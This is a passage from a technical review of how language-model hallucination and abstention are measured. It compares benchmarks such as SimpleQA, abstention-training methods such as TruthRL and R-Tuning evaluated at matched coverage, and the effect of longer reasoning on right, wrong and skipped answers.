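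They tested the extrapolation by giving five models four prompts that encouraged abstention to different degrees. If the index measures a lasting ability, it should stay the same as the abstention rate changes. They report an average change of 0.07 between the most and least abstaining runs, as a fraction of each model's mean index, but increases offset decreases in that average. The average size of the change, regardless of direction, is 0.18, compared with 0.49 for attempted accuracy and 0.54 for the F-score. The index is therefore much steadier than the other two measures, though less steady than the reported 0.07 suggests.

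Most of the instability comes from Gemma-3-12B, a small model that answered only about 5% of SimpleQA questions correctly. Its index varied by 0.42 of its mean. In the full results, its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.07 to 0.19, which excludes the published estimate of 0.25. When a model answers so few questions correctly, the data provide little evidence about which questions it should have skipped. Pan and colleagues warn that the index needs more questions than simpler scores do to be stable.

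Their direct check of the normal assumption is less convincing. They fitted three alternative distributions and found that the normal one did best on average. But once its totals are fixed, a two-by-two table has only one free number, which a distribution with one adjustable parameter can usually match exactly. A good fit at one abstention rate is therefore weak evidence about the curve's shape at other rates. The prompt experiment is better evidence, as is the finding that the index correlates at 85% with an AUROC based on 100 answers to each question.

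Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest index of the 16 models, at 0.52 each, while GPT-4.1 had 0.28. The Claude models' frequent abstentions were therefore far from random and better targeted than GPT-4.1's. This comparison is less certain because Claude Sonnet 4 abstained on 85% of questions and GPT-4.1 on 6%, and with so wide a gap, the result depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. Even the best index was well short of 1, which fits the weak discrimination that other studies have found.

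### What developers and testers print

OpenAI's 2024 SimpleQA paper reports the shares of correct, wrong and unattempted answers for every model, along with accuracy on attempted questions and the F-score. Readers can see, for example, that all eight models gave more wrong answers than correct ones. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card gives the correct and wrong shares for SimpleQA, so readers can calculate the abstention rate by subtraction.

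Haas and colleagues at Google report accuracy, attempted accuracy, the share attempted and the share "hedged", their heading for answers graded not attempted. Claude Opus 4 was wrong on 16% of all questions and GPT-5 on 44%, because Claude Opus 4 attempted only 36% of the questions while GPT-5 attempted 95%. Both were right on about 54% of the questions they attempted, so users had no more reason to trust an answer from one than from the other. Claude Sonnet 4 abstained about as often as Claude Opus 4, but only 37% of its attempted answers were right.

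For AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues report the index, accuracy and hallucination rate. A reader can calculate the share of wrong answers from the accuracy and hallucination rate, but not the abstention rate, because the remainder combines abstentions with partially correct answers. A column for each grade would solve this.

Reports should also include the prompt alongside the results. Haas and colleagues used the models' standard settings, while Jackson and colleagues told every model to answer only if it was confident and said that abstaining was better than being wrong. A model that took "confident" to mean 90% sure would skip many questions it had at least an even chance of getting right, even though answering them would have raised its index. Its abstention rate would then depend partly on how it interpreted "confident".

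### When abstaining more is an improvement

The case for more abstention starts from the incentive to guess that accuracy creates. OpenAI compares accuracy-only grading to a multiple-choice test, where a wild guess may earn a point but a blank earns nothing. A model asked for a stranger's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it. On average, that guess scores slightly more than abstaining under accuracy, but loses 0.99 points if each wrong answer subtracts a point.

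In a 2025 preprint, researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech imagine two models with the same knowledge. One says so when it is unsure and never hallucinates, while the other guesses. The one that guesses scores higher on any test that gives no credit for abstaining, which includes most of the tests that developers compete on. The researchers doubt that additional hallucination benchmarks can offset this, since they would be outnumbered by tests that reward guessing. They would rather change how the main benchmarks score abstention. Santosh Vempala, the Georgia Tech co-author, has proposed giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for expressing uncertainty and a negative score for an error.

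The revised version of Kalai and colleagues' paper, published in *Nature* in May 2026, states in its title that evaluating models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations. On this view, a model that abstains more may be a real improvement even if it has learned nothing. A model's ability to recognise some of its own errors doesn't help the user if it still answers every question. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, system B above is worth twice as much to the user as system A, whether the gain comes from better knowledge or more abstention.

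The reply is that this is a choice of operating point, and developers should report it as one. System B is better only for people whose penalty for an error is above 0.6. Someone brainstorming quiz questions, who will check every answer, may set a much lower penalty and would lose 15 right answers by switching from A to B. The developer of system A might also reach B's operating point, or a better one, by adding a filter. Calling B's lower error rate a reduction in hallucination obscures both points.

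The two positions are more compatible than they sound, because Kalai and colleagues address what benchmarks should reward, while the reply addresses what a claim of improvement has to disclose. A quiz and a pharmacy need different penalties for wrong answers, so anyone who scores abstention has to say which penalty they used. Running the same test with several stated penalties would be more informative, because if a model adjusts its answers to each one, the results would show several of its operating points.

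### Hedged answers and confident errors

All of these scores assume that a model either answers or abstains. Many responses do something in between, such as giving a likely answer and adding that it may be wrong. The SimpleQA grader ignores this caveat, so the model gets no credit for it.

The boundary between incorrect and unattempted answers can be arbitrary when a response lists several possibilities. Asked for the names of Barack Obama's children, a model might offer Malia and Sasha, or Malia and Jackie, or Joey and Malia. The original SimpleQA grader's instructions class such a response as incorrect. Haas and colleagues class it as not attempted unless the model settles on one candidate, so a model gains nothing by listing guesses. Their rule is sensible, but a model's error rate can be lower on their benchmark than on the original without any change in its behaviour.

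Yona and colleagues propose to count only confident errors as hallucinations. In their view, a wrong answer with a suitable warning is a hypothesis for the user to consider, so a model needn't choose between withholding an uncertain answer and presenting it as fact. They would judge the warning by whether it matches the model's own uncertainty, meaning how likely the model is to give a conflicting answer when asked again. By this standard, a model that gives the same false answer every time should state it confidently, and they call the result an honest mistake.

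Counting only confident errors would recreate the original problem, since a model could reach zero by hedging every answer. Yona and colleagues recognise that uniform hedging tells the user nothing, so they want each warning to reflect the uncertainty of that answer. A report would then need five grades instead of three: confident right answers, confident wrong answers, right answers with a warning, wrong answers with a warning, and abstentions.

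Hedging preserves more right answers than abstaining only for users who can verify the uncertain ones. Suppose system A attached warnings to 30 of its 40 wrong answers and 15 of its 50 right ones. It would make 10 confident errors, compared with 15 for system B if B stated all its answers confidently, and both would give 35 confident right answers. Users who could check A's doubtful answers would find 15 more right ones among them, but users who acted only on the confident answers would lose those 15, just as if A had abstained.

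## Comparing methods at the same answer rate

Zhang and colleagues imagine two models, one that answers 5% of questions and one that answers 80%. They can be compared fairly only at the same answer rate. An evaluator would keep the second model's most confident answers, enough to cover 5% of the questions, and count the errors among them.

Zhang and colleagues use this comparison to judge two families of methods. Selective answering leaves the model unchanged and withholds an answer when a separate confidence score is too low, so an operator can choose any coverage. Abstention training teaches the model when to decline, so training determines the coverage.

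### The test, step by step

Suppose the trained model answers 727 of 1,000 test questions, and the baseline, which is the same model before abstention training, answers all 1,000. The evaluator ranks the baseline's answers by confidence, breaking ties at random, and keeps the top 727. Both systems then have a coverage of 72.7%, and the evaluator compares their risks.

This procedure sets the baseline's threshold on the test questions, which an operator couldn't do in advance. This is harmless in a comparison because the evaluator uses only the number of answers to keep, not which of them are right.

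Comparisons also need a rule for malformed output. Zhang and colleagues dropped every question on which any of the compared systems broke the answer format or repeated itself endlessly. Most of these failures came from untrained models, so counting them as errors would have overstated the benefit of training.

The baseline's performance depends on the quality of its confidence score, and Zhang and colleagues tried four. The simplest is the average log-probability of the words in the answer. Another, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to "True" when asked whether its own answer is true. The other two are semantic entropy, which they calculated from ten extra answers per question, and a probe, which they fitted on training questions whose answers they had graded.

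### Splitting risk into two parts

Zhang and colleagues track each question from the starting model to the final system to distinguish better answers from better choices about which answers to withhold.

Suppose there are N questions and the starting model gets W₀ of them wrong. The final system answers a share c of the questions. Of the W₀ wrong answers, some become right (F, for fixed), some disappear because the system abstains (X), and the rest stay wrong. Some answers that were right become wrong (B, for broken). The number of errors left is

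W = W₀ − (F − B) − X

Dividing by the cN questions answered gives the risk:

risk = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) · G_dis

Here r₀ = W₀/N is the starting model's risk at full coverage. G_ans = (F − B)/(cN), which Zhang and colleagues call answering ability, is the net number of corrected answers as a share of the answers given. G_dis = X/((1 − c)N), which they call distinguishing ability, or rejection precision, is the share of withheld questions that the starting model got wrong. At matched coverage, r₀ and c are the same for both systems, so any difference in risk must come from G_ans or G_dis.

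For example, a starting model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it abstains on 30 questions, including 24 of those it originally got wrong. Among the 70 it still answers, it has corrected a net 4 errors. That leaves 40 − 4 − 24 = 12 errors in 70 answers, a risk of 17.1%. Dividing 40, 4 and 24 by 70 gives the three terms in the formula, 57.1%, 5.7% and 34.3%.

A filter on the starting model corrects nothing, so its G_ans is zero. With the same rejection precision of 80%, it would leave 16 errors in 70 answers, or 22.9%. Filtering alone would reach 17.1% only if 28 of the 30 withheld answers were wrong, a rejection precision of 93%. Correcting four answers therefore lowers the error rate here as much as raising rejection precision from 80% to 93%.

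The factor (1 − c)/c, where c is coverage, determines how much rejection precision affects risk. At 90% coverage the factor is about 0.11, so a one-point gain in rejection precision lowers risk by about a tenth of a point. At 20% coverage it is 4, so the same gain lowers risk by four points.

### Three training methods and their published gains

R-Tuning is the oldest of the three methods that Zhang and colleagues tested. It fine-tunes the model on examples that end with "I am sure" or "I am unsure", depending on whether the model originally got the question right. The other two use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several responses to each question and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a right answer +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. *UCPO* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the reward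 for abstaining during training, based on how often the model is currently right, wrong or unsure on each question.

The published results mix changes in coverage with changes in quality. Wei and colleagues ran R-Tuning on Qwen2.5-7B, without search, as a baseline for TruthRL. On average across four question sets, wrong answers fell from 61% to 11% of all questions, but right answers also fell, from 23% to 10%, and coverage fell from 84% to 21%.

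TruthRL's headline result is on CRAG, a question set for which the model received retrieved documents. Wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B fell from 43.5% to 19.4% of all questions, and right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. Coverage therefore fell by about 16 points while errors fell by 24. A filter cannot remove more errors than the answers it withholds, so at least some of the gain must have come from better answers. Anyone can apply this check to published results that report the shares of right, wrong and abstained answers, but it can confirm better answering only when errors fall by more than coverage.

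Abstention alone could more easily explain UCPO's published gain on MMLU-Redux2, a multiple-choice exam. Attempted accuracy for Qwen3-8B rose from 87.2% to 91.7%, but the reported F-score implies that coverage fell from 100% to about 87% and overall accuracy from 87% to 80%. A filter on the original model would match these results if 43% of the answers it withheld were wrong. Only 13% of all the original answers are wrong, so the filter would need some ability to detect errors, but it could be well short of perfect.

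### What survived at matched coverage

Zhang and colleagues retrained all three methods on the same data and ran TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining. They used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before answering. The questions came from Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, and the models had no access to documents.

The table gives mean risk over the nine pairings of model and question set, with TruthRL also averaged over its three rewards. Only figures in the same row are comparable, because each method has its own coverage.

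| Method | Mean coverage | Risk of the trained model | Starting model with semantic entropy | Starting model with probe | Accuracy-trained model with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 43% | 29.0% | 23.6% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 56% | 27.4% | 31.2% | 31.4% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 41% | 32.0% | 24.6% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than their starting models did with a filter that withheld the least confident answers. On these tasks, an operator would have been better off using the filter and skipping the abstention training. The comparison may be unfair to UCPO, which Zeng and colleagues tested on mathematics and multiple-choice questions with eight sampled responses per question, whereas Zhang and colleagues sampled five.

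TruthRL beat its filtered starting model. Its mean risk was nearly 4 points lower than the starting model's with semantic entropy, and it had the lower risk in 24 of 27 comparisons. So the operator couldn't have got all of its gain by raising a threshold on the original model.

The decomposition, which Zhang and colleagues applied to TruthRL with its standard reward of zero for abstaining, shows that that gain came from better answers. The starting model had wrongly answered 84.29% of the questions TruthRL declined and 84.64% of those declined using semantic entropy, so the two methods were about equally good at choosing what to withhold. But TruthRL also corrected a net 5.07% of the answers it gave. This lowered its risk by about 5 points relative to semantic entropy, whose slightly better selection reduced the overall difference to 4.4 points.

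With a weaker filter, the same experiment would have suggested that TruthRL was very good at choosing when to abstain. The average log-probability of the answer had a rejection precision of only 59%, and P(True) reached 75%. On TriviaQA with Qwen2.5-7B, where TruthRL's risk was 16%, the published figures imply a risk of about 38% for the log-probability filter, compared with 22% for semantic entropy.

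All three of TruthRL's losses to semantic entropy were with Qwen3-8B on PopQA, where TruthRL answered about a fifth of the questions. With the standard reward, its rejection precision there was 89.0%, compared with 90.0% for semantic entropy. At such low coverage, that one-point gap added about 4 points of risk, more than TruthRL's better answering removed.

Wei and colleagues attribute TruthRL's improvement to a better ability to recognise the limits of its knowledge. The two accounts partly agree. TruthRL abstains much more sensibly than the untrained model does without a filter. Filtering the untrained model's answers by semantic entropy gives almost the same selection, so the information was already in the model, and training seems to have taught it to act on that information. In Wei and colleagues' preliminary experiment, the untrained Llama-3.1-8B gave fewer wrong answers and abstained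 more as it voted over more sampled responses, which is consistent with this explanation.

The decomposition is exact as arithmetic, but it can credit some abstentions wrongly. Suppose the trained model abstains on a question that the starting model got right but the trained model would now get wrong. The abstention spares the user an error, but the formula counts it as the loss of a right answer because it scores every abstention by the starting model's answer. TruthRL may be better at abstaining when it would be wrong than its rejection precision suggests. Forcing it to answer the questions it skipped, as in the second run used for the Refusal Index, would help settle this.

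### Training for accuracy, then filtering

If TruthRL's advantage comes from answering questions better, an equally well-trained model with a filter should match it. Zhang and colleagues call this method TAPS, for "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select". The model gets +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, so training gives it no incentive to abstain. After training, a confidence score determines which answers to withhold.

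With a probe as the filter, TAPS's mean risk was 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's, 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning's and 9.4 points lower than UCPO's. Most of the margin over R-Tuning and UCPO existed before accuracy training, since the filtered starting models already beat both. Accuracy training lowered risk in 81 of 90 comparisons with the filtered starting model, by 3.6 points on average.

TAPS's margin over TruthRL is fragile. TruthRL won 10 of the 27 comparisons, all on the two models that don't reason at length by default. TAPS's mean risk on those two models was 0.3 points higher, so its whole average advantage came from Qwen3-8B, where its mean risk was 5 points lower. With semantic entropy in place of the probe, the overall advantage shrank to 0.2 points. The 27 comparisons are also not fully independent, because TruthRL's three versions of each model had nearly the same coverage.

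Randomness in training is another reason not to rely on a 1.5-point difference. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained every version of Qwen3-14B three times with different random seeds. One change to the reward improved their score in two runs and worsened it in the third.

TAPS and TruthRL appear to perform about equally well on ordinary instruction-tuned models, and TAPS may be better on reasoning models. Even equal performance weakens the case for abstention training, because TAPS achieves it without teaching the model to abstain and lets the operator change the coverage later.

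### Why a trained model gives only one point

When a trained model abstains, it gives the operator no answer to release, so nobody can raise its coverage afterwards. One way to get different levels of coverage is to train several versions with different rewards for abstaining. With +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and r for an abstention, answering has the higher expected reward when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + r)/2. This threshold is 25% for r = −0.5, 50% for r = 0 and 75% for r = +0.5, so coverage should fall steadily as r rises.

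In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, coverage barely changed across the three rewards, averaging 55.4%, 55.8% and 55.4%, respectively. The three versions differed by less than 5 points in eight of the nine pairings of model and question set. In the ninth, coverage moved the wrong way, because the version that lost the most reward by abstaining abstained the most.

They also tried harsher penalties for abstention on Qwen2.5-7B. At r = −1, where the penalty for abstaining equals the penalty for an error, the model answered nearly everything. At r = −0.9, coverage dropped abruptly, even though the model should still have answered whenever it had more than a 5% chance of being right. Further increases in r made little difference.

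Zeng and colleagues found even more extreme behaviour with fixed rewards. Qwen3-8B did well on mathematics and hardly ever abstained. Llama-3.1-8B did badly on the same material and ended up abstaining on everything when the reward for abstaining was at least half that for a right answer. They trace this to the common practice of scoring each response against the average of its group. An abstention scores below average when most responses in the group are right, so training discourages it, and above average when most are wrong, so training encourages it.

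*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general mechanism. Suppose the model answers with probability p, controlled by an internal score v. A small change in v changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, which is close to zero when p is near zero. If answering every question loses points on average, training pushes v down. Because the model uses much of the same machinery for all questions, v falls for easy questions as well as hard ones.

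The same factor p(1 − p) appears in the pull on v from a KL penalty, which developers usually add to keep the model close to the original and expect to prevent this kind of decline. Once the model has almost stopped answering, both this pull and the effect of rewarding right answers are therefore weak. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative value towards zero, so the training curve looks like progress.

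Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with 500 questions that it could reliably answer. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When forced to answer, it still got 94% to 97% right. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed as fast and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

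This explains why adjusting the reward is a poor way to control coverage, but not why TruthRL has the coverage it does. The theory predicts that the model will abstain on almost every question, whereas TruthRL's coverage in Zhang and colleagues' tests ranged from 19% to 92% and was higher on question sets the model knew more about. Che and colleagues designed their training mix so that answering everything would lose points, and they made the model choose between answering and abstaining with its first word. They suggest that TruthRL may avoid near-total abstention because answering everything in its training data would not lose points, especially when the model can read retrieved documents.

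Wei and colleagues' own results fit that suggestion. With retrieved documents, TruthRL abstained on 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of CRAG questions at rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5. Adjusting the reward can therefore control the abstention rate in some settings, although each new value requires another training run. Raising the reward from 0 to +0.5 removed 3.6 wrong answers per hundred questions but also 6.1 right ones.

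Asking for more caution in the prompt has little effect either. Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with prompts that stated how confident it should be before answering. Raising that threshold from 65% to 85% lowered its coverage of TriviaQA by only about 2 points.

### When the test can mislead

A matched-coverage test compares methods at only one coverage, and their ranking may differ at others. Zhang and colleagues added a probe to TruthRL for Qwen3-8B to lower its coverage further and plot part of a curve. On Natural Questions and PopQA, the combination sometimes beat TAPS at low coverage but lost to it near TruthRL's original coverage. On TriviaQA, the two curves nearly coincided. An operator who needs very few errors might therefore prefer TruthRL with the probe, even where TAPS wins the matched-coverage test.

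Closed commercial models are harder to test. A probe needs access to the model's activations, and the log-probability filter needs token probabilities. Semantic entropy needs only repeated answers, but it multiplies the cost of each question. The decomposition is even harder to apply because it requires the same model before and after training, and companies rarely release both.

Even with full access, the filter may be too weak a baseline for a fair comparison. When Huang and colleagues withheld the least confident fifth of their models' high-probability answers, accuracy rose by only 3.1 to 5.5 points. For their Qwen model, it rose from 73.8% to 79.3%, while a perfect filter would have reached about 92%. A trained model might beat such a baseline only because the filter's confidence score is poor.

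A learned filter can do considerably better than a simple one. Terven and colleagues trained a separate selector to predict whether Qwen3-14B's answers were right and compared it with P(True) on identical answers. At the looser of two confidence thresholds, both filters released about 40% of the answers, with a risk of 16.2% for the selector and 23.0% for P(True). Since the answers were the same, the selector's lower risk came entirely from choosing better which ones to withhold. The paper's headline figures, a coverage of 30.9% against 20.2% and a risk of 14.5% against 23.0%, are less suited to this comparison because they combine both thresholds, and at the stricter one P(True) released only two of the 2,000 answers.

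The selector's thresholds didn't carry over to other questions, though. Terven and colleagues set them on TriviaQA and applied them to Natural Questions. The looser threshold should have kept risk below 35%, but the actual risk was 45.7%. So a method can outperform others at matched coverage and still make far more errors than its operator expects.

Grading errors affect the comparison too. People checked 300 of the automated grades in Zhang and colleagues' experiment and agreed with 91% of them. Of the 27 disagreements, 25 were right answers that the grader failed to credit, so the published risks are probably too high. The untrained, accuracy-trained and TruthRL models each had 8 or 9 of these mistakes per hundred answers, which suggests the rankings are sound. But a hundred answers per model are too few to rule out a bias of a point or two, and TAPS and TruthRL differ by no more than that.

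Zhang and colleagues tested only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on short questions without documents, and they suggest trying larger models and search-assisted answering next. Wei and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama with TruthRL. Averaged over four question sets, its coverage fell from 79.3% to 71.9% and its wrong answers fell from 28.6% to 21.0% of all questions, while right answers stayed at about 51%. To match that, a filter on the original model would have had to withhold almost only wrong answers. This suggests that better answering contributed to the gain at that size too, but nobody has published a matched-coverage comparison with a strong filter to show how much.

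## Where the errors went when models reasoned longer or were told to hedge

A matched-coverage test needs a confidence score for every answer. An evaluator can do a simpler check with only the grades from two runs of one model on the same questions, such as one with little reasoning and one with a lot. For each error that disappears between the runs, the evaluator checks whether a correct answer or an abstention replaced it.

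### Following each question

*Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) gives the full count in a table that crosses the three grades a model can get before training with the three it can get afterwards. Here is an invented example with 100 questions.

| First run | Right in second run | Wrong in second run | Unattempted in second run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 34 | 1 | 5 | 40 |
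| Wrong | 4 | 26 | 20 | 50 |
| Unattempted | 0 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Total | 38 | 28 | 34 | 100 |

Of the 50 original errors, 24 disappeared, and 20 of those became abstentions. Replacing a wrong answer with an abstention is a good decision, but the overall benefit depends on how many right answers disappeared too. Here the model lost 6 right answers and gained 4, so overall it gave 22 fewer wrong answers and 2 fewer right ones. If 25 right answers had become abstentions instead of 5, the row for wrong answers would be the same, but the model would have ended with only 18 right answers.

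Yang and colleagues therefore score abstentions both on questions the model used to get right and on those it did not. Their over-conservativeness score is the share of previously right answers that the model now declines to give (5 out of 40 in the example). Their prudence score is the share of abstentions among the questions that the model got right neither before nor after (29 out of 56). The honesty score is the average of prudence and one minus over-conservativeness. A model that used to answer everything and then abstained at random would score 50% however often it abstained, so only a higher score is evidence that a model abstains on the right questions.

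### More reasoning, about the same accuracy

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) applied a narrower version of this count to 14 reasoning models. They tested the models without search or other tools on 800 questions from SimpleQA and 824 from FRAMES, where most questions require combining several facts. A later version of the paper adds a third question set. To make a model reason longer, they raised its effort setting or token budget, or added the word "Wait" whenever it tried to stop.

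The prompt told most of the models to answer only if they were sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". Given this instruction, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 abstained on more than 80% of questions, so Zhao and colleagues removed it for those two models. This makes the two models' error rates not comparable with the others'.

For most models, longer reasoning barely changed accuracy. o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens and got almost the same share of questions right. The share of all SimpleQA questions answered wrongly changed much more. It rose by 25 percentage points for gpt-oss-20b, 12 for o3-mini and 9 for GPT-5, and fell by 4 for Grok-3 mini and 12 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B.

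Zhao and colleagues then looked at individual questions. For Grok-3 mini on SimpleQA, 93.1% of the errors that disappeared with more reasoning became abstentions. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the figure was 88.8%. Conversely, 95.0% of gpt-oss-20b's new errors were on questions it had declined at low effort. They conclude that changes in hallucination come mostly from changes in a model's willingness to answer.

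Much of this follows from the totals. Right, wrong and unattempted answers must add up to 100%, so if accuracy stays level, every extra error means one fewer abstention. The 95.0% is also less striking than it looks, because a new error can only come from a question the model previously got right or skipped, and small models get very few of these questions right. In one of the study's settings, Qwen3-8B got 3.3% of SimpleQA questions right and skipped 66.7%. If new errors had fallen at random across those two groups, about 95% would have been on questions it had skipped.

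All 14 models date from 2025, and nobody appears to have published the same count for newer ones. Developers have since had good reason to change how readily their models abstain, so the effect could easily have changed direction.

### Setting right answers beside the errors

Zhao and colleagues didn't report how many right answers became abstentions, but their accuracy figures show the net result. An appendix compares several models with reasoning off and on. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures.

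| Model and question set | Reasoning | Right | Wrong | Unattempted | Attempted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, SimpleQA | off | 20.1% | 24.5% | 55.4% | 45% |
| | on | 41.4% | 14.9% | 43.7% | 74% |
| GPT-5, FRAMES | off | 14.6% | 10.4% | 75.0% | 58% |
| | on | 64.9% | 15.4% | 19.7% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA | off | 12.6% | 29.1% | 58.3% | 30% |
| | on | 22.4% | 48.1% | 29.5% | 32% |
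| Qwen3-8B, SimpleQA | off | 3.8% | 77.1% | 19.1% | 5% |
| | on | 3.3% | 30.0% | 66.7% | 10% |

GPT-5 improved on both axes on SimpleQA. On FRAMES it made more errors with reasoning than without, but it also got 50 more questions right per hundred. Gemini 2.5 Flash made 19 more errors per hundred SimpleQA questions, but it answered many more questions and its answers were no less reliable than before.

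Qwen3-8B is the opposite case. Its error rate fell by 47 points, nearly all through abstention, but the share of questions it answered correctly fell by only half a point, to 3.3%. Random abstention down to the same coverage would have removed almost as many errors but left only 1.6% of questions answered correctly, so reasoning did help the model choose which questions to answer. The error rate barely reflects this improvement because the model had so few correct answers to lose.

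The same caution applies to majority voting. Zhao and colleagues sampled 15 responses to each question and took the most common one, and errors fell for all five models they tried. Abstentions replaced 74% of the errors that disappeared for GPT-5 mini, 80% for o3-mini and 97% for Qwen3-8B. But GPT-5 mini's errors fell by 8 points while its accuracy rose by about 1, so a user gets fewer wrong answers without losing right ones overall. This is a real gain from better selection, though it requires 15 responses per question.

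*REIN* (2026) directly counts what happens to right answers when a model drafts an answer, reflects on it, and then gives a final answer or abstains. After reflection, 82 of 747 wrong drafts became right (11.0%) and 22 of 2,454 right drafts became wrong (0.9%), a net gain of 60 right answers. But the model also ended with 262 outputs that gave no substantive answer, most of which, according to the paper, came from wrong or unreliable drafts. If more than 60 of these outputs replaced right drafts, reflection lowered the total number of right answers.

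In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), a gpt-oss model answered 468 questions correctly without pressure but lost 67 of those right answers when a user insisted on a wrong one. It abstained on 34 of the 67, adopted the user's error on 19, made a different error on 12 and gave no single answer on 2. Counting only new errors would have missed about half of these losses.

### When more reasoning did help

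Google's Gemini 2.5 models were the main exception to the flat accuracy. On SimpleQA, Flash and Pro each gained more than 6 points of accuracy as their reasoning budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but they did not improve further at 2,048. Zhao and colleagues found that the smallest budget often cut off the reasoning midway. One FRAMES question was who would have been Prime Minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. With 256 tokens, Pro worked out only her new birth year, 1958, and answered Harold Macmillan. With 512, it worked out that the relevant year was 1968 and correctly answered Harold Wilson.

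For Pro on FRAMES, 71.5% of the errors that disappeared between those two budgets became right answers. When interrupted at the low budget, Flash abstained on 41.2% of FRAMES questions, compared with 25.6% for Pro, so it had fewer errors to correct and more skipped questions that it could get wrong with the larger budget.

Zhao and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why reasoning has limited value for obscure facts. They treat the right answer A as one of m equally likely candidates that no other fact helps to predict. All reasoning without tools is then further processing of what the trained model p̂ already contains, and processing can't add information about A. If I is the information about A in the model, the final answer R̂ to a question c satisfies

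Pr(R̂ ≠ A | c) ≥ 1 − (I + log 2) / log m

If a model has no information about a stranger's birthday and must choose among 365 candidates, the bound implies that it will fail at least 88% of the time. But the formula counts an abstention as a failure, so the theorem limits how many right answers reasoning can produce but not how many wrong answers it can turn into abstentions.

The theorem also does not show that models already retrieve everything they contain. GPT-5 evidently did not, since its accuracy on SimpleQA doubled when it was allowed to reason. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) finds that reasoning helps with factual questions mostly by improving recall of stored facts, not by breaking a question into steps. One explanation it tests is that writing down related facts makes the right answer easier to retrieve. The two papers are compatible if a little reasoning recovers most of the facts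 that can be recovered and further reasoning adds little, which is how Zhao and colleagues read their results.

It is less clear why longer reasoning would make a model more willing to guess. Asked when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of the AI association AAAI, gpt-oss-20b abstained at low effort. At high effort, it returned repeatedly to 2005, fabricated a line in his CV that confirmed the date, and wrongly answered 2005. Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias. As further evidence, they report that the wrong answer first appears 46% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. But gpt-oss-20b's reasoning was more than eight times as long at high effort, so the wrong answer probably appeared later in absolute terms.

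### Keeping the right answers fixed

Yona and colleagues recommend comparing methods by how many right answers they keep at a fixed error rate. Huang and colleagues instead required each method to keep at least 97% of the right answers, then counted the errors it removed. They used 4,422 answers from four models to test methods that leave the trained model unchanged. Half the answers were right, and the models had assigned each answer a probability of at least 95%.

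An error counts as removed if the model abstains, hedges or gives the right answer instead. The hedging prompt told the model to say "I do not know" unless it was completely confident. In self-correction, the model was asked to review its first answer. DoLa, a decoding method, adjusts the final layer's word scores using those of an earlier layer. The entropy threshold withholds an answer if the model spreads its probability too widely over possible words. Each cell below gives the share of wrong answers removed, then the share of right answers kept.

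| Method | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Tulu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 3.7% / 99.8% | 0.5% / 100% | 3.2% / 99.7% | 0.5% / 98.8% |
| Hedging prompt | 7.8% / 97.2% | 74.8% / 65.2% | 5.0% / 98.7% | 18.3% / 92.0% |
| Self-correction | 6.8% / 99.2% | 6.0% / 99.3% | 13.4% / 93.6% | 99.5% / 1.9% |
| Vote over five samples | 6.3% / 99.0% | 1.5% / 100% | 5.2% / 99.5% | 4.6% / 98.6% |
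| DoLa | 6.2% / 99.5% | 5.7% / 80.5% | 3.4% / 99.0% | 2.2% / 98.3% |
| Entropy threshold, tuned | 8.3% / 97.7% | 7.7% / 98.3% | 7.4% / 98.7% | 4.8% / 99.0% |
| Entropy threshold, untuned | 42.0% / 83.5% | 28.2% / 88.5% | 60.1% / 67.1% | 65.1% / 53.5% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the methods remove at most 4.8% to 8.3% of confident errors at 97% retention. The tuned entropy threshold produced that range across the four models, and several other methods did worse. Even these figures overstate the methods' effect, since up to 3.7% of the errors disappeared with no intervention.

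Without the retention requirement, some of the same methods look very effective. Self-correction removed 99.5% of Tulu 3's confident errors, but only because the model withdrew nearly everything, including 407 of about 415 right answers. The hedging prompt removed three quarters of Qwen3-8B's errors and a third of its right answers. This is far better than random abstention, which would have removed only a third of the errors, but it's still a poor tradeoff in practice. Outside the balanced test, Qwen3-8B gave about three confident right answers for every confident wrong one, so the prompt would remove roughly 1.35 right answers for each error.

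The paper's summary table reports the same 65.2% retention for the hedging prompt on LLaMA-3-8B as the appendix does, but its 5.6% reduction in errors is hard to reconcile with the appendix's figure. This section uses the appendix, which is more trustworthy because its percentages agree with its counts of lost answers.

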